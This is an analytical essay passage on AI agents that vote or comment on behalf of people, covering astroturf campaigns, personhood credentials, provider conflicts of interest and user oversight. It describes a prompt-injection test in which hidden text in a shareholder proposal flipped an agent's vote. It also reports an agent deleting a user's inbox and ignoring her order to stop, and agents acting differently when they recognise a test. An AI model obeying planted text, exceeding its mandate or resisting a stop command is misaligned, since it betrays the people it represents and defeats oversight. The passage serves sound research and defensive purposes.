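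The campaign's effect is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed they had helped change the outcome, but he had an interest in taking credit. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and that a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge.

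A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area provides better evidence of unauthorised names. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied sending emails in their names that opposed local air rules. The Common Sense Coalition had sent the emails through another platform, Speak4, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the oil company had funded the group. By then, regulators had recommended delaying the rules.

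### What a call-back can establish

Contacting the named senders takes little effort, but five replies provide very little evidence. Even if those five were a random selection, the share of unauthorised letters could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They also may not have been typical. Someone whose name was misused may be angry and keen to answer, or may never receive the message because the organiser made up her email address. Without any assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the share among all 172 could be as low as 2% or as high as 99%.

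An agency can do better by choosing names at random, contacting people within days, and trying phone and post when email fails. It should include the letter and ask only whether the person agreed to send it. If 5% of the names in a batch were unauthorised, 60 replies would include at least one denial about 95% of the time. If 100 people replied and none denied agreeing, the share of unauthorised names would probably be below 3%, provided the people who replied resembled the rest.

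The agency can use a sample to judge how far to trust a batch of letters, but not to identify which letters outside the sample are false. A sample may be enough for a consultation, but in a vote the board has to know which ballots to remove.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human being, and it doesn't reveal who they are. The idea grew out of decades of work on anonymous credentials. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a general proposal for dealing with AI-powered deception. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the person's activities on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.

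To get a credential, Ana might show her passport at the town hall. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have one from it, then signs a credential linked to a secret number on her phone. When she joins a city consultation, her phone computes

pseudonym = *F*(secret, website),

where *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards to find the secret. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to a credential signed by the issuer but reveals nothing else. If Ana tries to register again, *F* produces the same pseudonym and the website refuses her. On another website she gets a different pseudonym. Adler and colleagues don't insist on a particular method, but this is a common one.

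The method works for agents only if the system counts the people behind them. Xia and colleagues point out that an agent has no body to scan and is easy to copy, and that no current standard lets a system count distinct AI voters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends one root credential per human, with every agent visibly tied to its principal. If Ana ran two agents, both would present the same pseudonym, so the city would know they had the same principal without learning that it was Ana.

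Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. Ana could then hold one credential from each. A few extra accounts do little harm on a social network, but a few extra votes can change a result. If the cooperative accepted credentials from two issuers, 21 of the levy's 90 opponents could vote twice and defeat it. The deciding body therefore has to choose one issuer for a counted vote, which gives that issuer more power.

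An issuer could create false credentials for its own use, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. An auditor could compare the number of credentials with the number of people enrolled, but would find it harder to detect enrolled people who didn't exist. A strict system also shuts out people without official identity documents, who number about 850 million according to figures Adler and colleagues cite.

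People can also rent out or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. Something similar happened at Idena, a small blockchain network whose members prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same time, so nobody can do it twice. Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman found in *Compressed to 0* that a few operators had paid people to solve the puzzles but controlled those people's accounts themselves.

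One response is to test people repeatedly. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes regular tasks that require a person's attention in real time, so keeping many rented identities active would take a lot of human time. But if Ana had to solve a puzzle whenever her agent voted, she would lose much of the time the agent saves her. Delegation also makes renting harder to detect, since a member who rents out his vote authorises an agent just as Ana does.

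The largest personhood system is World ID, formerly part of Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. It had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, has since promoted it as a way for AI agents to show that there is a distinct human behind them. Regulators have objected to how it collects data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning in March 2024, and in January 2025 Brazil's authority banned it from paying people for scans because the money could undermine free consent. Payment also attracts people who might sell the credential afterwards. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked. Their paper states that it does not endorse World ID.

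With Proof's x401 protocol, a website that receives verified names can count them, but the principals are then no longer anonymous to it.

### Cheaper measures

Many groups can avoid personhood credentials altogether.

| Measure | Invented people | Names used without consent | One person with many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership roll with a login | Stops them if the roll is honest | Stops this unless someone steals or borrows a login | Stops extra votes, since each member has one ballot |
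| Calling back a sample | May reveal them, though they can't reply | Estimates how common this is | Usually misses it |
| Limit on submissions per agent | No effect | No effect | No effect, since the person can start another agent |
| Personhood credential from one issuer | Stops them if the issuer is honest | Doesn't check names, but limits what each culprit can do | Stops extra votes |

The cooperative already has a membership roll, which, unlike a personhood credential, also shows whether a person is a member. If Ana uses two agents from different providers, the system can keep only the last ballot submitted for her. The system is still vulnerable to whoever maintains the roll. To guard against 21 invented members, someone other than the secretary should compare the roll with the flats' ownership records.

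A cap per agent achieves little because agents are easy to copy. A cap per provider, like the legal limits on human proxies, doesn't show whether the provider's customers are real. A small fee for each submission would deter some mass submissions, but it would also deter people with little money.

### Votes, reasons and anonymity

A vote gives every eligible person the same weight, so the count is wrong as soon as someone votes twice. A consultation that weighs reasons is less vulnerable to duplicates. If 14,369 people write that electric heaters would force them to rewire their homes, the air district has one argument to answer, and would have to answer it just as carefully if only one person had sent it.

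Identity still matters when a comment is evidence about its writer. A letter from a mother about her son's asthma loses most of its value if the mother and son are invented. Identity also matters when officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, which a board that usually gets only a handful may be tempted to do. But even if all 23,700 comments in the two large batches had been genuine, they would have come from about 0.14% of the district's residents, who would not have been a random sample. To find out what residents want, the district should survey a random sample. It could also announce in advance that it will group comments by argument and ignore how many comments make each argument.

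Identity checks can silence people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A tenant may not want her landlord to know she supports a heating rule, and an employee may know something about his company that the regulator should hear. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a case about unsigned leaflets against a school tax, the US Supreme Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent."

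This objection is weaker against checks on voters, since a secret ballot lets officials verify who votes without learning how. It is much stronger in a consultation, and a personhood credential answers only part of it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may fear exposure even when the cryptography protects them, and that readers may dismiss anyone who comments without a credential. Readers can also sometimes identify a writer from the text. If only one flat in Ana's building is under the roof, they can tell that an unsigned complaint about the attic insulation came from that flat.

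In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue more broadly that systems for identifying, registering and licensing agents add another layer of automated control and leave less room for human action. This is a good reason to demand proof of identity only where the count depends on it. The cooperative could require a login to vote on the levy and still accept unsigned comments about it, as long as the board judges those comments by their reasons and doesn't count them.

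## Loyalty and resistance to manipulation

Even if every ballot comes from a real member who voted only once, some of the agents may be working for somebody else. Suppose one provider runs agents for sixty members of the cooperative. A gas supplier that would lose money if the building needed less heating pays the provider to change eleven votes on the insulation levy from yes to no. That is enough to defeat the levy, and all the credentials are still valid.

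Loyalty is the duty to serve the principal's interests ahead of the provider's or anyone else's. Ana's agent might fail to serve her because the provider's interests conflict with hers, because the underlying model is biased toward one side, or because somebody has written a text to win its vote.

### What the law expects of a human agent

A human agent must avoid conflicts of interest, not profit secretly from the role, keep the principal's information confidential, and tell her what she would want to know. Nobody can sue a program, so in Ana's case these duties would have to fall on the provider.

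An agent has a conflict of interest when it has a reason to serve someone other than its principal. Suppose Ana's agent is bargaining with a neighbour's agent over the levy and the bicycle storage. If one provider runs both agents, that provider is acting for both sides. A human agent may do this only if both principals know and agree.

The rule against secret profit applies even if the principal loses nothing. Cedar Capital advised investors on buying a Monte Carlo hotel for €211.5 million while taking a €10 million commission from the seller. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the commission belonged to the investors, who didn't have to prove that they had paid too much. If an insulation firm paid Ana's provider for each yes vote, the provider would break the same rule even if she would have voted yes anyway.

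Confidentiality means the provider may use Ana's profile only to represent her. Candour means it has to tell her about its advertising contract with the insulation firm before she relies on the agent.

Loyalty is different from fidelity. If Ana's agent votes exactly as she would have but the provider sells her profile, the agent was accurate but the provider betrayed her. A fidelity score can also hide a bought vote. If an agent votes as Ana would on 39 of the year's 40 ballots but as the gas supplier wants on the levy, it is still 97.5% accurate, far above the 62% that the Stanford students' agents achieved.

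Robustness, the ability to keep working properly when someone tries to interfere, is another separate quality. An agent may treat a false claim in a proposal as true even when its provider has no conflict of interest, so better incentives for the provider wouldn't fix the problem.

### How a provider can tilt votes

A provider can influence votes without taking a bribe. Every agent needs a rule for ballots on which its principal's profile gives it too little information, and "follow the board's recommendation" is an easy choice. If each of the sixty agents is unsure on about a quarter of ballots, the board gains about fifteen votes per ballot. A provider that sells its voting software to the board has a reason to prefer this rule.

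Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to come from companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media, or from firms trying to replace them. They call these agents "platform agents". A platform mediates between two sides and takes something from both, unlike a lawyer, who represents one client. An agent would also have far more information about its user than today's advertising systems do, which could make manipulation more effective.

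The interest can be political too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Chinese models must comply with rules set under the Communist Party, and that access to other leading models depends on a few Silicon Valley executives.

Ana may not be able to detect any of this by reading what her agent writes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells its user to stand up. The message would be the same whether the agent sent it because her vital signs suggest a health risk or because her insurer wants her to comply with its rules. The paper, based on a workshop of thirty experts, lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among those who can shape an agent through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives without attacking it.

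### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan Chase's investment business shows how a large institution handles such conflicts. Like many investors, it used to get research from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings. ISS and Glass Lewis have most of this market. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan was replacing its proxy advisers in the United States with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. The platform would manage voting, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

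*J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, in The Daily Upside, quotes an internal memo that describes the bank as the first major investment firm to "fully eliminate any reliance on external proxy advisors" in its US voting. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that the change would be complete in the first quarter of 2026.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a more modest use of AI, to assess filings, gather data and summarise research for those 3,000 meetings. Since 1 April 2026, the firm has not used proxy advisers' research in the United States, except where a conflict of interest or a legal requirement obliges it to hand over a vote.

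People at JPMorgan set the principles and remain responsible for the votes. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), regional committees of senior investment, legal, compliance and risk staff approve the guidelines every year. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, though staff can depart from them if they record why, and others leave staff to judge each case. Proxy IQ is therefore closer to an adviser than a representative agent, at least as JPMorgan describes the process.

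Press and blog accounts sometimes wrongly suggest that an AI now votes $7 trillion of shares. JPMorgan's asset and wealth business had $7.3 trillion in client assets at the end of 2025, but that includes cash, bonds and money it doesn't manage. The asset management arm had $4.3 trillion, of which about $1.3 trillion was in its equities category.

Dropping the proxy advisers removes one outside influence, but JPMorgan still has conflicts of interest. J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that the company holding the vote may be a client, or that another part of the bank may be advising it on defending against an activist investor. The firm can then exclude the staff concerned, apply a fixed guideline or pass the vote to an independent service. In some cases where the bank is an adviser, the firm may ask its committee for permission to cast the vote itself, but only against the proposal.

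None of this gives clients control over the principles. JPMorgan acknowledges that clients may want votes that serve their interests but don't fit its policies. An AI that applied those policies perfectly would be loyal to JPMorgan's view of what is good for investors, even when a client disagreed with it.

### Leanings built into the model

A model can favour one side even if nobody paid for that result. In a proxy fight, an activist investor puts up its own candidates for a company's board and asks shareholders to elect them. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in nearly 50 such contests from 2023 to 2025. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati) describes the results, and *Proxy Voting* (Ervine, 2026) adds some of the figures below.

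| | For the company | For the activist | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, on average | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Actual results | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini backed companies least often, in 23% of contests, and Perplexity most often, in 41%. If the 37% is a simple average, ChatGPT and Claude must also have been close to 41%, so most of the variation between models came from Gemini.

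The table doesn't prove that the models were wrong. Shareholders' votes don't measure what was good for them, and ISS has its own critics. Kekst CNC also advises companies on how to communicate in these fights, so it has a business interest in telling them that AI is a new audience to win over. The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone delegating a vote. In 38% of the contests, a model changed its answer at least once when the researchers repeated the question at different times and places.

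Ervine quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who considers this the wrong test because an agent should follow its investor's policy instead of the model's default. The founder is right about agents with a good profile. But Ervine points out that small shareholders may just ask a chatbot, and Ana's agent would also rely largely on the model's default on subjects her profile doesn't cover.

The Dutch data protection authority ran a more independent test before the country's election in October 2025, comparing four chatbots with two established voting guides. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. One chatbot picked those two more than 80% of the time. Some other parties almost never came first, even for voters whose views matched the party's positions.

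These chatbots had received the voters' views, so a profile doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The chatbots tended to send voters on each side to that side's most prominent party, rather than simply leaning left or right. This would especially harm voters with less typical views. In the experiment with imaginary Americans, by contrast, models drifted towards their own liberal defaults when they had to judge what was good for someone.

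The wording of a policy can also bias recommendations. In *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos describe two pilots of Proxywise AI, a voting tool they are developing. Its recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than an institution's past votes would suggest, often because the institution had written its policy in very general terms. For example, a fund that supports "transparency" may have voted against many reports that would make a company more transparent. The developers correct this by adding examples and comparing the tool's recommendations with past votes.

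### Text written to win an agent's vote

An agent has to read a proposal before voting on it, and whoever wrote the proposal usually wants a particular result. In a "prompt injection", someone hides instructions for the AI in text it is supposed to treat only as information. This can work because a model receives its user's instructions and the document as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other.

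Andrew Hall, a political scientist, tested this in 2026 on an agent he had built for himself, as he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He and Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote a summary of his views on how companies should be run, including his support for transparency and his dislike of proposals that put ideology before evidence. He then gave the agent a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own.

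Hall then hid text in the proposal that the model could read but a person couldn't see. The hidden text falsely described the proposal as a routine request supported by large investors and proxy advisers, and instructed the agent to vote for it. The agent switched to yes.

This result comes from one proposal and one model, which newer models have since replaced, so it can't show how often such an attack would work. Hall notes that advanced models often recognise hidden text and refuse to follow it. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, on a vote that matters, and can test many versions of a proposal on the same model before submitting one.

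For a second test, Hall instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to vote according to ISS's principles. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals. Small changes to his instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often it agreed. Hall doesn't report testing the successful instructions on proposals he hadn't used to improve the agent, so it might do worse on new ones.

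This agent resisted most attempts to sway it by rewording proposals and did better than the same model without ISS's principles, which suggests that specific instructions offer some protection. It still reversed its vote on a proposal asking Disney for a report on its diversity programmes, after Hall added a visible section claiming that major investors saw the subject as a priority. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

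In both successful attacks, the added text made claims about who supported the proposal. Hall recommends telling agents to give such claims little weight and to concentrate on what the proposal would require. That seems sensible, though some people want to follow an organisation they trust. If Ana does, her agent could check that organisation's own website instead of relying on the proposal's claim.

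The cooperative can help by having its board publish each proposal as plain text, after removing anything a reader can't see, so that members and agents get the same document. This would stop the hidden message about Microsoft but not the visible section about Disney. It also depends on the board, which wrote the levy proposal and wants it to pass.

An agent that searches the web can pick up material published by interested parties. In the Kekst CNC study, press releases made up nearly a third of the sources that the chatbots cited, compared with 6% for leading news outlets. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should issue more releases to "flood the zone". Publishing a press release is legal and doesn't deceive anyone by itself. But if an agent treats twenty copies of one release on automated websites as twenty sources, it gives one side's argument far too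 much weight.

Text can persuade an agent without manipulating it. If the board explains that members can pay the levy in instalments, Ana's agent may have a good reason to change its vote. A fair test is whether the text would still work if Ana could see it and knew its purpose. She would probably welcome the news about instalments and object to a hidden command.

### A legal duty for providers

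Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating online companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Lawmakers could require providers of voting agents to put their users first, disclose conflicts of interest and hand over any secret payment. As in the hotel case, Ana wouldn't have to prove that the money changed her vote, which would often be impossible.

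Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. This objection is strongest against a provider that earns its money from advertising. It is weaker if Ana pays a subscription, because the company then earns its money by keeping her as a customer, though she might not notice if it also had another source of income.

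Investment firms show that such a duty can work alongside a profitable business. The US Investment Advisers Act requires them to have procedures for conflicts of interest in voting, which is partly why JPMorgan has such detailed rules. JPMorgan has a large compliance staff to apply them, but a small company that runs voting agents for housing cooperatives may have no independent service to vote in its place when it has a conflict of interest. In that case, its agent could abstain and tell Ana to vote herself.

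Providers would also try to get around the duty through their terms of use. Under American agency law, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest only if the agent has told her the material facts. A line about "commercial partners" in a long contract shouldn't be enough. The provider should disclose the conflict alongside the ballot and identify the firm: "We receive advertising money from the company that would install this insulation."

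A legal duty does little to correct a model's leanings, since a provider may honestly believe its agent is neutral. It also doesn't stop an outsider from deceiving the agent, although it could require the provider to take reasonable precautions.

### Agents under the user's control

Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" that would act only for their users and run on the users' own devices or in an encrypted private cloud. They recommend public investment in computing power and in models that platforms don't own. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, matter most here because a company can't later change the copy on Ana's computer.

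They also call for common standards that let agents from different makers communicate, and for competition rules that stop platforms from blocking them. Agents could carry credentials certifying a duty to the user, and independent clearinghouses would watch for collusion and fraud between agents. The simplest way for the cooperative to apply these ideas would be to require the board to accept agents from any provider that meets its security requirements, including an agent Ana runs herself.

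User control mainly addresses the provider's conflicts of interest. If Ana runs an open model at home, no advertiser can pay a provider to change the model's instructions. But the model keeps any leanings it learned in training, and a hidden command in a proposal could still change its behavior. Hall wrote his agent's instructions himself, but that didn't protect it.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". They assume that few people will build their own agents and that small companies will do it for them with open models. Those companies could later start serving platforms or advertisers. Platform agents may also be more convenient, and people have often chosen convenience over control.

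### Choosing a model and testing for weak spots

Hall suggests offering people a range of models with different political outlooks instead of one that claims to be neutral. The Kekst CNC figures show that the choice of model can matter. But all four models backed companies less often than ISS did, so switching between them would not have removed the lean they shared. A model labelled "conservative" or "progressive" might also repeat the mistake in the Dutch test by treating Ana as a typical member of one camp.

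Letting people choose among models would also make their agents harder to exploit with one text, if people chose many different models. But people tend to settle on a few popular products. Hall imagines a future in which three systems control 80% of shareholder votes. A company wanting to influence the result would then study three models instead of persuading millions of people.

Hall also wants tools that warn people when a small change in wording reverses an agent's vote. The agents' randomness makes this harder. If Ana's agent votes yes on the original proposal and no on a reworded one, it might have changed its vote even if the wording had stayed the same.

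The tester therefore has to run each version several times. Suppose the agent votes yes in nine out of ten runs on the original and eight out of ten on the rewording. That difference could easily be chance. If it votes yes nine times on the original and only twice on the rewording, the wording almost certainly affects its vote, and Ana should decide for herself. If it splits five to five on both, its vote varies even when the wording stays the same, so it has no stable view to represent.

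The rewording must keep the proposal's factual claims the same, and neither the proposer nor the provider should write it. Even then, the test will miss a lie that is repeated in every version. If the proposal claims that insulation saves 900 euros a year when the true figure is 500, the agent may vote yes each time. Catching the lie would require a separate check against the engineer's report.

### Independent audits

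An auditor can look for a bought vote by changing only who benefits. Suppose the auditor gives copies of the 200 members' agents two versions of the levy with the same price and savings. The provider's advertiser would do the work in one version, and an unrelated firm would do it in the other. If 120 agents vote for the advertiser's version and only 100 for the other, the levy passes only when the advertiser benefits. The auditor should repeat both runs to rule out chance and then ask the provider to explain the difference.

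Similar pairs can expose political leanings. The auditor could swap the name of the party or group that supports a proposal, or compare votes for invented members with opposite views. The Dutch authority could test its chatbots from outside because anyone can ask them questions. The auditor would need special access to test an agent that works only inside the cooperative's voting system.

Records of the agent's reasoning help, but they are weaker evidence than its votes. Koster and colleagues' tool collects evidence before deciding on a vote, quotes the filings behind its claims, and records which policy rules it applied. If Hall's false claims about investors had passed through such a system, a reviewer could have seen that they came from the proposal. But someone would still have to check the record, and a model's written explanation may leave out what influenced its decision.

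One audit before launch isn't enough, because the provider may later change the model, its instructions or its tools. Jenkins and colleagues recommend continuous checks and warn that agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests after every important change and make some of them look like ordinary ballots. The provider also shouldn't be able to choose a lenient auditor and pay it directly, so the cooperative could charge providers a fee and select the auditor itself.

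### The privacy of the preference profile

The better an agent represents Ana, the more it has to know about her. Her profile might include her politics, her savings, her plans to move and her opinion of the neighbours. A loyal agent keeps this information confidential because someone could use it against her. A contractor who learns that she would accept a levy of 5,000 euros has less reason to offer the work for 4,000. A campaigner could use her profile to find out which argument would frighten her.

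Ana's behaviour can also reveal things she never wrote down. Jenkins and colleagues mention that someone who often asks an agent to read messages aloud may reveal an eyesight problem. Similarly, if Ana keeps asking whether she can delay payment, the provider can guess that she is short of money.

European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a provider would normally need Ana's explicit consent to process them. In practice, though, consent doesn't limit how much the agent collects. The provider could ask for and keep only what past ballots suggest it will need. It could also store her views on national politics separately from her reasons about repairs, so that an agent voting on the levy would read only those reasons.

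Running the agent on Ana's own device would keep the profile away from the provider, but it might require a less capable model. Business contracts with model companies offer weaker protection. Koster and colleagues use services whose terms prohibit training on customers' data or retaining it, but Ana would have to trust the companies to comply.

Vitalik Buterin has suggested sealed computation for decisions that depend on confidential documents. A personal agent would read the documents inside the sealed system and release only its judgement, so the person it represents wouldn't see the documents and nobody else would see her profile. This protects the data, but a model that is biased or easy to manipulate would remain so.

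The profile also needs protection from tampering. An attacker who can edit an agent's memory can influence later votes without having to deceive the agent each time. If the agent learns from the building's group chat, a neighbour could write there that Ana has always opposed building work, and the claim might end up in her profile. The agent should record the source of each entry and ask Ana before adding anything that other people say about her.

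Audits can also expose the profile. For most tests, the auditor can use invented members or volunteers who agree to share their profiles. If Ana complains about a particular vote, she could release the records for that ballot and keep the rest private.

A user who leaves a provider should be able to take her profile with her. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent with years of information about its user serves her better than a new one can, which makes it hard to switch even when she no longer trusts the company. A common file format would help her move that information to a new agent. She would also want the old provider to delete its copy, but she could not easily check that it had.

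## Oversight by the person represented

A loyal agent that nobody has tampered with will still misread Ana sometimes, and she is usually the only person who can tell. Oversight is her power, in practice as well as on paper, to see, correct, stop and replace the agent. She needs four abilities for this:

1. Knowing what the agent did. Ana can find out that it voted no on the levy.
2. Understanding why. She can see that it relied on her remark about keeping costs low.
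3. Changing it in time. She can replace the no with a yes before the poll closes.
4. Withdrawing the agent. She can end its mandate, and the board then rejects its ballots.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If Ana gets a notice the morning after the count, she learns about the vote too late to change it. If the notice arrives in time but includes only the agent's "no" vote, she has to read the whole proposal to judge that vote, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

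Understanding is probably the hardest to provide. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, though about 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. These people can read code and logs, which Ana probably can't.

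Even if a provider gives Ana all four abilities, she may never use them. The board can test the software to check whether the abilities exist, but to learn whether members use them, it needs to know how many opened a notice, corrected a vote or switched off an agent. Low numbers are hard to interpret, because a member who never corrects her agent may be satisfied, busy or unaware that it has voted.

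### Approval before each act

There are four main ways to arrange Ana's oversight, and a provider can combine them.

| Arrangement | What Ana does | When she can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | Confirms every ballot | Before the vote |
| Asking only when unsure | Answers the agent's questions | Before the vote, if the agent detects that it is unsure |
| Review afterwards | Reads notices and corrects votes | Until the poll closes |
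| Standing limits with a stop button | Sets rules once and can halt the agent | In advance if a rule covers the case, otherwise only if she is watching |

Approving each act in advance seems to give the person represented the most control. The best evidence on how people use this kind of approval comes from programmers, whose agents ask for permission to run commands or change files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

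Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research company replaced one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

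Some programmers also say they approve requests without reading them carefully. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is likely to be higher because the answers were self-reported.

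Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents working with files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. "Approve vote: no on proposal 14?" also leaves the effect unclear. Ana could judge the request if it described the vote as rejecting a 4,000-euro levy that would save her about 500 euros a year.

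People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single permission requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that the coding agent showed them and 3% of the single requests. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they were reading them. Ana might therefore have more control if she answers one question in January about how her agent should treat building costs than if she confirms 40 ballots during the year.

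### Standing limits and a stop button

Ana could set rules in advance instead of approving each act. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

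People in one group approved or refused each action. In another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in the last group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the automated check. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they usually approved the action. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

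Yan can't show why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt their rules already protected them. The difference from the automated check was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Still, the result suggests that a rule saves effort only when it settles a question, as "Never vote on the bylaws" does for Ana. If her rule is "Ask me about the bylaws", she still has to decide later.

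A stop button is for cases the rules don't cover. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button therefore has to cut off the agent's access to the voting system. Even then, Ana has to notice the problem before she can press the button, and pressing it can't undo a vote after the count.

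### Patterns that no single vote reveals

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking individual acts can miss the main problem. In their example, an agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar or short notice. But over a week it turns away students disproportionately often, because they tend to ask late. The professor cares a great deal about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would reveal it.

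Ana's agent could similarly vote to postpone repairs to the gutters, the boiler and the roof, each time for a sensible reason, until the building leaks. If she reviewed the votes one at a time, she might approve all of them. A summary of the whole year would show the pattern, but it might come too late to prevent the damage.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person set out a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda would cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back. Ana's agenda, for example, could require the agent to contact her after voting against three repairs in a row. After each period of work, the person inspects the results and revises the agenda.

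They accept that nobody can list all of Ana's reasons in advance, so they rely on repeated revision. But this only works if she comes back to inspect and revise, and few people did so on the one public platform that has tested it.

### Habermolt

Habermolt relies mainly on review by the user afterwards. When an agent joins a deliberation during a scheduled check, it writes its user's opinion from memory without contacting her. If she sends it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews her about the topic.

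Agents can also propose statements that the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If majorities prefer one statement to each of the others, it wins. If the majorities form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory.

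Deliberations have no rounds, so people can join or change things at any time. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. If Ana's agent runs once a week, a statement she detests could stay in the middle of her ranking for several days. When a user edits her agent's contribution, the platform recalculates the winner immediately.

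Each user gets a weekly email about one of her agent's recent actions. A language model compares the actions she hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory of her and picks the one most likely to misrepresent her. The email links to a page where she can edit the text, withdraw it or have the agent rewrite it. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but the check can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. If Ana's agent has wrongly recorded that she cares only about cost, a vote against every repair will look faithful.

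By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores for more similar opinions. The mean score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for opinions written after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is".

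Agents that people ran on their own systems scored 0.747, so the sameness probably didn't come from one model. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the agents filled gaps in their information with their models' default answers, even though the platform instructed them to say when they had no clear position to report.

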